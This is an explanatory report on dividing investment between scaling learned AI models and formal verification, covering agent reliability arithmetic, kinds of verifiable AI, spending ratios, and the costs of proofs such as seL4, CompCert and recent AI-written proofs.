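# How to split investment between scaling AI models and building verifiable AI systems

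## What scaled models and verifiable systems are

Funders of artificial intelligence can divide their money between scaling and formal verification. Scaling means giving systems that learn from data more computing power, data and training so that they can do more. Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case, and some researchers want to extend it to AI. Scaling gets by far the larger share of the money. To judge whether that share is right, public agencies, foundations, investors and AI laboratories need to know what each kind of spending produces. The word "verifiable" is especially confusing because it covers several products that have little else in common.

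### Learned models and what scaling buys

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights, run text through the model, and adjust each weight in the direction that makes the model's predictions slightly better. The trained model works, but the engineers have no list of the rules it follows.

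Most of the money goes to computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on running finished models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their finances when they went public. During parts of 2025, MiniMax spent 45% of its total on research computing and 15% on staff, while Z.ai spent 59% and 23%.

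AI developers spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. These figures are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. The quoted cost of "training a model" understates the cost of scaling several times over because it leaves out this other spending.

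### Why a learned model's reliability is an estimate

A scaled model has no list of rules to inspect, so developers find out how well it works by testing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, describes a widely used method. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert, runs an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step work on its own) on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The main result is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This result measures performance on a sample of tasks, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current sample.

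Test results need careful generalization even when failures are easy to count. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. According to the paper, one may conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The tester would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident. The estimate also holds only while driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

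Small failure rates also compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error makes the whole task fail. Its chance of succeeding is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the general formula, pⁿ for n steps with success rate p, and notes that a 95% success rate per step gives a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without error.

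The same arithmetic supports scaling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in per-step accuracy let models complete much longer tasks. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693.

Real agents depart from this model in different directions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because a model makes more errors when it can see its earlier ones. Using larger models did not fix this, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline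 as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, for every model tested.

Compared with the constant rate, Hamilton's curve predicts more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, where high reliability matters. If an agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks, the constant rate predicts 99% reliability on tasks of about seven minutes. Hamilton's curve, with the typical value he found, predicts that reliability only on tasks of about 25 seconds. A rival curve that fits the data slightly better gives a length about twenty times Hamilton's. The 37% is therefore a baseline for reasoning, and nobody yet knows how today's agents behave at the level of reliability that much useful work requires.

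Scaling may not improve reliability as fast as it improves ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Reliability had improved only slightly over two years of increasingly capable models. The consistency score is strict, giving 0.64 out of 1 to an agent that succeeds on a task in nine runs out of ten. The models all date from before February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

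Checking every step can keep errors from compounding without a better model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each step repeatedly until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. With 99% accuracy per answer and a required lead of three, their formula puts the chance of choosing a wrong answer at any given step at about one in a million, so the 100-step task succeeds 99.99% of the time. Using relatively small models, they completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, without a mistake. Voting works as long as the right answer is the most likely one at each step, but it selects the wrong answer when most of the samples share the same mistake.

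### What a proof adds

A proof is a check without that weakness. A small program that returns the absolute value of a whole number shows why. If x is zero or more, it returns x; otherwise, it returns −x. Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Someone who tests the program on a thousand random inputs will almost certainly see only right answers.

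The program is still wrong for exactly one input, the lowest number in the range. That number has no positive counterpart, and on most machines negating it returns the same negative number. A thousand random tests have about a one in four million chance of including it.

Now try to prove that the result is never negative. There are two cases. If x is zero or more, the result is x, and the claim holds. If x is below zero, the result is −x, which is positive provided that −x fits into 32 bits, and for one number it doesn't. The proof gets stuck, and the place where it gets stuck is the bug. Once the programmer stores the result in 64 bits, both cases go through, and a two-line argument covers all 4.3 billion inputs. (A patient tester could run 4.3 billion inputs too. For a program that takes two 64-bit numbers there are more than 10³⁸ combinations, and nobody could.)

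"The result is never negative" is the specification, the precise statement that the program is proved to satisfy. It is a poor specification because a program that always returns zero also satisfies it. It has to add that the result equals either x or −x, and no proof would reveal that omission. For this reason, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, separates the question of whether the builders built the system right from whether they built the right system, and a proof answers only the first.

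The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". For the little program, one assumption is that the chip does arithmetic correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Funders should also be careful with the word "verification" on its own, because the *Singapore Consensus* uses it for any justification that a system meets its specification, including testing.

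Proofs about real software can run to thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in them. So engineers write the proof in a formal language and give it to a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts it only if every step follows. Lean, a language for writing both mathematics and software, has a proof checker at its core. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding it may take months. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Anyone relying on the result has to trust that code and read the specification, but doesn't have to trust or even understand whatever found the proof.

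### Four things that funders call verifiable

The most literal form of verifiable AI is a neural network with a proven property. For example, we might want to prove that a network that labels road signs will give the same label to a particular photograph of a stop sign if the brightness of any pixels changes by up to 1%. There are too many altered photographs to test individually, so a proof tool calculates the range of values each unit in the network could produce. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool repeats this through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the claim holds.

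The proof covers only that photograph and its close neighbours, so it doesn't cover a stop sign under snow. In this simple form, the calculation also ignores the fact that a and b may move together, so the ranges get looser at every layer and, in a big network, soon become too wide to prove anything. More refined tools do better, but in 2025 the *Singapore Consensus* judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

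A gatekeeper checks a network's output without changing the network itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a robot delivering packages in a warehouse full of workers and other robots. Suppose a large learned model proposes the robot's route. The gatekeeper has a formal world model, which is a mathematical description of the warehouse and of how things in it can move, and it releases the route only with a proof that the route leads to no collision. This works even if no one can interpret the model that proposed the route. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that build on arrangements like this one.

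The proof here covers the released route in the warehouse as described. If forklifts use a corridor that the description shows as empty, the robot may still hit one even though the proof is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by showing that if the description is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, that lower bound is again 37% over 100 steps. A second learned model that scores routes as safe or unsafe may be a useful filter, but without a proven bound, its error rate is another statistical estimate.

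AI can also write the software that gets verified. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models translate programs from C, an old language prone to memory errors, into Rust, a newer one that prevents many of them. The models would also prove that the new program does what the old one did and lacks certain classes of security hole. In 2024 researchers had managed this only for simple programs. The proof covers the Rust code, for the inputs and attackers that the specification allows. If the C program calculated a tax wrongly, the Rust program will too. The proof shows nothing about the language model, which the customer can delete once the code is delivered.

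The most ambitious project is to build AI systems from parts that engineers designed to be analysed. One way is to take a trained network, work out what algorithm it has learned, and rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code that can be proved correct. If a network had learned to add binary numbers, the result would be a short program with a carry digit, plus a proof that it adds numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies only to the program, and the original network may well have been wrong on long numbers.

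It is an open question how much of a model's knowledge such a rewriting would preserve. The *Singapore Consensus* observes that a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother. Another approach computes a controller directly from a specification and a model of its surroundings, without learning. Delgrange calls such controllers correct by design, but adds that they need an explicit, finite model and an exhaustive search through it, which makes them impractical in the open-ended settings where learning works best.

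Several companies, including one that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded, train "world models", networks that learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. These are learned models and should be budgeted separately from verifiable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they could support, and they give a trained black-box simulator a 1. Delgrange would like agents to learn world models that a verifier can also analyse, each with a measure of its own error. This is still a research agenda, but if it worked, the distinction between learned and verifiable systems would be less clear.

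The other is hardware that records who ran which model, where, and with how much computing power. People who work on international agreements call this verification, meaning a check that someone kept to the rules. The *Singapore Consensus* classifies it as monitoring, which seems right, because even a perfect record of where a model ran doesn't show what the model will do.

### Where scale and proof need each other

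A gatekeeper needs something to propose plans, and a verified program needs something to write it. In both cases the obvious candidate is a large learned model, and the checker changes what that model's unreliability costs. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten. On its own that is useless. With a proof checker that rejects the other nine, 44 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one valid proof, and a wrong one does not get through. A better model that succeeds half the time needs seven attempts. Scaling, in this arrangement, buys cheaper proofs. (The attempts are never fully independent, and a model that lacks the key idea may fail all 44 times.)

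Spending on checkers also helps scaling. A proof checker marks every attempted proof as valid or invalid, and developers can train models on the results. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a loop in which a model attempts proofs, the checker identifies the valid ones, and these become training data. Delgrange proposes a similar method for models that write formal descriptions of their surroundings, with the verifier's result as the reward.

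For gatekeepers and AI-written proofs, then, the useful question for a funder is how much checking to fund for each unit of generation, not whether to back scaling or verification. Scaling and verification compete more directly in the other two projects. Proving things about a network gets harder with each round of scaling, and rewriting learned algorithms as verified code is meant to replace the network.

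## Counting what is spent on each today

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. The most visible dedicated funding for verifiable systems comes to about $450 million, spread over several years. The ratio is about 1,600 to one, but it is a poor guide to anyone's budget. Much of the first sum does not go toward improving models, and the four companies also do an unknown amount of formal verification themselves. Other defensible methods give ratios ranging from about 5,000 to one to near parity per employee.

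### What the capital spending pays for

Capital spending is money for things that last for years, such as data centres and chips. The $720–740 billion is the sum of forecasts that the companies gave investors in October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of "as much as $828 billion" by using the top of each range and including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

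Some of this money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, $27.6 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to parts of the business outside its cloud division. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the industry's AI spending pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

Even the AI chips are mostly used for purposes other than building the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes serving its own Gemini models to companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements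 that people see on Instagram.

The total also counts the full price of equipment and buildings in the year they are bought, although they are used for many years. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centres that last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies bought in those proportions, and the buildings lasted 20 years, the 2026 purchases would cost about $92 billion for each year of use. A fair comparison with an annual research budget would add that figure to the yearly cost of equipment bought earlier.

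Capital spending figures also miss some costs. Meta has committed to fund only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished buildings. Most of the construction cost will therefore appear in someone else's accounts, while Meta pays rent for years.

### Separating research from serving customers

AI developers' own computing bills come closer to what they spend on scaling. These bills cover research and training, which may produce a better model, and inference, which means running finished models for customers. Spending on inference doesn't improve a model directly, though the revenue it brings in may pay for later research.

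Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the even split still holds, about $25 billion of that would go to research, up from Epoch AI's figures of roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The $25 billion estimate may be too high, since the share going to customers was growing.

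Anthropic's computing spending has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion. Another quarter at the latest rate would bring the year to about $29 billion. Neither source separates research from serving customers. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's computing spending went to research, but the company has since gained many customers, so half seems a reasonable guess for 2026, or about $14 billion.

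Higher prices explain part of this growth. Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher prices. A developer in a hurry may pay more for the same number of chips, so a larger budget in dollars doesn't always mean more computing.

For the other three large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI, the only guide to spending is how much computing capacity they use. Epoch AI measures this in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 2.9 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and 6.1 million for all five developers. If the other three spend in proportion to their capacity, and also use half of it for research, the total for all five is about $80 billion, compared with $39 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

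The $80 billion figure is rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind alone ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips. Google may also pay less per chip than a company that rents, because it owns its chips. The figure leaves out salaries, smaller developers and all of China. It includes all research that uses a lab's computers, including safety research and any formal verification.

Adding these bills to the capital spending would count the same chips twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's capital spending includes the purchase of those chips, and Anthropic's computing bill includes the rent.

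### Who pays for verification

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs the largest public programme for which the funder itself gives a total. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million, or about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound. The money pays for open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity.

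The biggest private sum went to Axiom, a start-up that trains models to write proofs in Lean. Menlo Ventures, its lead investor, announced a $200 million round in *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026). Axiom had already raised $64 million in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). The round valued Axiom at $1.6 billion, but that is the price of the whole company and doesn't count as spending.

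Four other start-ups have announced smaller sums, and the figures for them come from press reports:

- &Truth is building tools that check code in several programming languages. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the company did not name its investors.
- Pramaana Labs checks a model's answer against the rules of a field such as tax and withholds the answer unless it can prove it correct, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026).
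- Theorem, which had four employees when VentureBeat reported its $6 million round, uses AI to write proofs about software.
- Sequent also proves that code obeys safety rules. Its first paying customer is a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

| Recipient | Sum | Date | Purpose | Closest kind of verifiable AI | Source |
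|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (UK, public) | £59 million | Programme total; new focus in May 2026 | Open tools for proving AI-written code and control systems correct | Verified code, with some gatekeeping | ARIA |
| Axiom (private) | $64 million | October 2025 | Models that write Lean proofs | Verified mathematics and code | SiliconANGLE |
| Axiom (private) | $200 million | March 2026 | Verifying AI-written code | Verified code and mathematics | Menlo Ventures |
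| Pramaana Labs (private) | $27 million | June 2026 | Checking AI answers in regulated fields | Gatekeeper | SiliconANGLE |
| &Truth (private) | $70 million | October 2026 | Automated proofs about code | Verified code | Kim |
| Theorem (private) | $6 million | 2025 or 2026 | Automated proofs about code | Verified code | VentureBeat |
| Sequent (private) | $2.2 million | November 2026 | Proofs that code obeys safety rules | Verified code | Dina |

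The sums in the table add up to about $446 million, of which $369 million is private. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, about eleven times that total, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

The total is a minimum because it leaves out Harmonic, another start-up that trains models to write Lean proofs, and two American public funders of formal methods, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also leaves out purely philanthropic money, such as grants from the AI for Math Fund, which supports AI tools for mathematics, and donations to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to design safer AI. A decision based on the table would need to include those budgets. If they came to five times the listed total, the ratio of 1,600 to one would fall to about 270 to one.

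Philanthropic and private money are also hard to separate. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose, and it described its backers as leaders in AI safety and venture capital. One of Sequent's two lead investors is the firm of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and led an early investment round in Anthropic. Some of these investors may accept a lower return than an ordinary fund would.

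Some of the verification money in the table will also pay for scaling, and may be spent on renting the same kind of chips that OpenAI uses. Axiom plans to use part of its $200 million to train its models on a growing collection of checked proofs, and Theorem wants more computing power for training.

### Three ratios and what each leaves out

The table lists money that recipients will spend over several years, while the capital spending is for one year. If the money lasts three years, which is a guess, verification gets about $150 million a year, and the four companies' capital spending is about 4,900 times as much. With SpaceX included and every forecast taken at its top, it is about 5,500 times as much. Comparing both sides over one year triples the ratio.

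This comparison shows how small the verification companies are next to the whole AI industry. It doesn't help much with dividing a research budget, since proof tools and Amazon warehouses don't compete for the same money. Spreading the cost of the 2026 purchases over their useful lives brings the ratio down to about 600 to one.

Estimated research spending is a better measure for a funder who cares about what AI will be able to do. The $80 billion for the five large developers is about 530 times the $150 million for verifiable AI. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, for which the evidence is stronger, the ratio is about 260. Both ratios include only computing on the scaling side, while a start-up's funding round also covers salaries and rent, so adding the labs' salaries would widen the gap.

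In May 2026 Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue at roughly $14 million a year per employee. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. Together these figures imply that Anthropic spends about $6.7 million a year per employee on computing, with perhaps half of that, $3.4 million, going to research.

In March 2026, Axiom had raised $264 million and had just over 30 employees. Spread over three years, that is at most $2.9 million per employee per year, close to Anthropic's figure. Theorem's $6 million for four people, spread over the same period, is $0.5 million per person per year, about a seventh of Anthropic's figure.

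The per-person comparison also has flaws. It counts all of Anthropic's employees, many of whom work in sales, support or administration. If only a third of the company's employees did research, it would spend about $10 million on research computing per researcher, more than three times Axiom's figure. Axiom is also the best-funded company in the table, and its money per person will shrink as it hires.

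In a field this small, adding up staff across organisations can also count the same person twice. In October, for example, Ullrich (2026) announced a new job as "Chief Lean Officer" at &Truth while keeping an existing role at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

Even so, the comparison suggests that people who work on verification are not short of money by the standards of an AI lab, at least in the best-funded start-up, and that the totals differ so much mainly because there are few such people and companies. A funder who wants to narrow the gap may therefore have to train new specialists as well as pay the existing ones.

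Venture capital allows a further comparison, between sums of the same type. In October 2026 a single start-up, TypeSafe AI, raised $870 million, more than twice all the private money in the table (*TypeSafe A raises Series AI*, 2026). Its product is a learned model that makes decisions inside other software. But "type-safe" is a programming term for code that cannot mix up certain kinds of data, so a careless search for verification companies would include TypeSafe AI and triple the private total.

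### Formal work inside AI labs and cloud firms

All of these ratios wrongly put the AI labs' spending on verification at zero. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's security researchers and Theorem used Anthropic's Claude models to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The table includes Theorem's small funding round but presumably not the cost of computing the 180 million lines of proof, because Anthropic would have recorded that with the rest of its computing.

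Google DeepMind has built AlphaProof Code, which generates machine-checked proofs that compiled programs do what their authors intended, according to a podcast summary, TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026). Its cost is also part of a budget counted as scaling in the ratios.

These hidden sums could easily be larger than the visible ones. If the five large developers spent 1% of their estimated research computing budgets on formal work, it would come to about $800 million a year, more than five times the annual spending implied by the table. The ratio of research spending to formal work spending would fall from about 530 to one to about 80 to one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the share is a tenth of a percent or several percent.

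The table also leaves out older uses of formal verification. Menlo Ventures puts the traditional market at "low single-digit billions of dollars", limited to critical systems at organisations such as NASA and Amazon's cloud division. Menlo has an interest in making this market look small beside the one it hopes Axiom will create. Even so, $2 billion a year would be about 13 times the annual spending on the new AI projects in the table. A government that wants reliable software should include the traditional market in its count, but a foundation that wants safer AI should probably leave most of it out.

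A funder with enough influence could improve the count by asking the large labs and cloud firms how many of their staff work on formal verification and what share of research computing those staff's projects use. The answers would change the estimate more than another search for start-up funding rounds would.

### How much goes to proofs about AI behaviour

The table's fifth column is relevant to a funder mainly concerned with what AI systems themselves will do. Axiom, &Truth, Theorem and Sequent together account for $342 million, or 77% of the money. All four produce verified artefacts (programs or theorems that come with a proof), but such proofs don't cover the model that wrote them.

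Pramaana is the only company in the table whose main product is a gatekeeper. Its $27 million is 6% of the total. Safeguarded AI is harder to place because its goals include guarantees for control systems as well as code, and the applications it lists range from secure software to balancing an electricity grid. A proof about a power grid controller would cover what an AI system does in the world, to the extent that the formal model of the grid is accurate. Counting the whole programme as gatekeeping would raise the gatekeeping share to about 23%. The real share is probably closer to 6%, because the programme currently focuses on cybersecurity.

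None of the budgets in the table is mainly for proving properties of neural networks or for building AI systems from parts designed to be analysed. University groups and public agencies do support such work, so the true figure is above zero. But the recent growth in private funding has gone almost entirely to code and mathematics, where a proof checker can grade every attempt and a customer may pay for the result. A $10 million foundation grant for proofs about neural networks would be larger than the Theorem and Sequent rounds combined.

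## Estimating what a proof costs

Before AI could write proofs, a team of specialists needed years to verify ten thousand lines of critical software. AI agents now write most of the proof, and in 2026 they did so for more than a hundred open-source libraries. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the specification matches what they meant, so this work makes up a growing share of the cost. Verifying neural networks is a separate problem, because the calculations become too large long before a network reaches the size of a frontier model.

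### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 more, nine for reusable tools and research and 11 for seL4 itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long and is written in Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.

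The team proved that the C code behaves only as the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and a program can't subvert it with a malformed request. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, and it left out the start-up code, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted only 7,500 lines of C as verified. Some of these gaps closed later. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues added proofs that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

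If we assume a person-year costs $200,000, the 11 person-years come to $2.2 million, or about $290 per verified line. Including the tools raises that to about $530. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six person-years of proof, or about $160 per line. Kernel and proof together would then cost twice a standard model's estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size. Klein and colleagues also cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4, but that comparison is relevant only to a buyer who would otherwise have paid for certification.

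Changing verified software also costs money, so a budget for software that will keep changing needs to include re-verification. When the seL4 team added a system call that bundled several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of access right changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

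CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, took less work for its size than seL4. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that the project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Of those lines, 14% were the compiler itself, 10% defined the languages involved, and 76% were the correctness proof. The project therefore took about half a person-year per thousand lines of compiler, compared with one and a half per thousand verified lines of seL4.

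Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that a compiler's specification is short, since the output program must behave as the input program does. The second is that a compiler works in separate passes, so its proof splits into separate pieces, while the parts of a microkernel all depend on one another.

Fisher and colleagues also collected figures for smaller systems, most of them research prototypes:

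| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel, including tools | 208,700 | 22.2 | 9,400 | Klein and colleagues |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 | Leroy |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 | under 5 | over 4,800 | Fisher and colleagues |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 20,500 | 1 | 20,500 | Fisher and colleagues |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 10,100 | under 2 | over 5,000 | Fisher and colleagues |
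| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 | 0.75 | 8,000 | Fisher and colleagues |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 | 0.5 | 11,000 | Fisher and colleagues |

Specialists working by hand thus produced very roughly 5,000 to 20,000 lines of proof a year. The number of lines of proof per line of code varied much more: about five in CompCert, 23 in seL4 and 100 in RockSalt. A program's length is therefore a poor basis for a budget. A funder would learn more by first paying for a proof of one typical component.

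### Partial proofs on a drone and a helicopter

Few buyers can afford to verify everything that runs on a vehicle. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested how much protection a partial proof gives. DARPA funded it partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed. Fisher and colleagues, whose account comes partly from inside DARPA, describe three 18-month phases.

At the start, a red team (professional hackers hired to break in) had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Engineers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new system was free of memory errors and would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks on it and failed to get in. In 16 months,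 the engineers had covered about ten times as many lines as the seL4 team. This was possible because most of the code had to meet a much weaker specification than seL4's.

In the second phase the programme added Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots or none. Its mission computer ran seL4, with flight-critical software in one partition and unverified Linux software in another. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. After six weeks they had not broken out of it or disrupted the flight of either vehicle. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying, which destroyed its camera software but did not affect its flight controls. The helicopter flew with a safety pilot, who noticed no difference in handling.

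One team's failure to break in during six weeks of testing doesn't rule out a cleverer attack. The tests also excluded physical access and faulty hardware, and a radio jammer could still have blocked the operator's messages. The engineers never verified Linux, because the proof of seL4 made that unnecessary. Funding one expensive proof of a component that keeps others apart can therefore protect a system containing a lot of cheap, unreliable software.

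### What AI agents have verified

In 2025, AI could write short verified programs, but not reliably. In the vericoding benchmark of September 2025, language models had to write programs for more than 12,000 formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language whose checker fills in many routine steps), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. Projects in 2026 went well beyond these tasks.

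Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for 123 libraries, starting from fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this as turning tests into proofs. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET, software converted each test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

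A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, so versions for the processors in most phones and personal computers would need their own proofs. "Does not crash" is also a much weaker property than the full correctness of seL4.

Outsiders can only guess the computing bill for such a project. Suppose a line of proof takes 12 tokens (word fragments) and a developer charges $25 per million tokens. Writing out the finished proofs once would cost about $54,000. Agents also read code and throw away failed attempts, and if they used 50 tokens for each one they kept, the bill before salaries would be $2.7 million, or $22,000 per library. Specialists writing 10,000 lines a year each would have needed 18,000 person-years to produce as many lines, although they would surely have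 found shorter proofs.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used Google DeepMind's system of that name to prove stronger properties of a single program, libsignal, the code library behind the encrypted messenger Signal. They proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read older messages. The proofs apply to the machine code of the unmodified library, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement of the same day, puts the proof at "over three million lines", so line counts are at best a loose measure of what a project achieved.

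Microsoft is using AI to write proofs for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for two algorithms that already run in test versions of Windows. Agents write most of the proofs, and people mainly review the specifications. Microsoft gives no costs, saying only that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

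Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because specialists had to work out what it was supposed to do. But all three of these projects verified code as its programmers had written it, so a funder no longer has to pay for a rewrite first.

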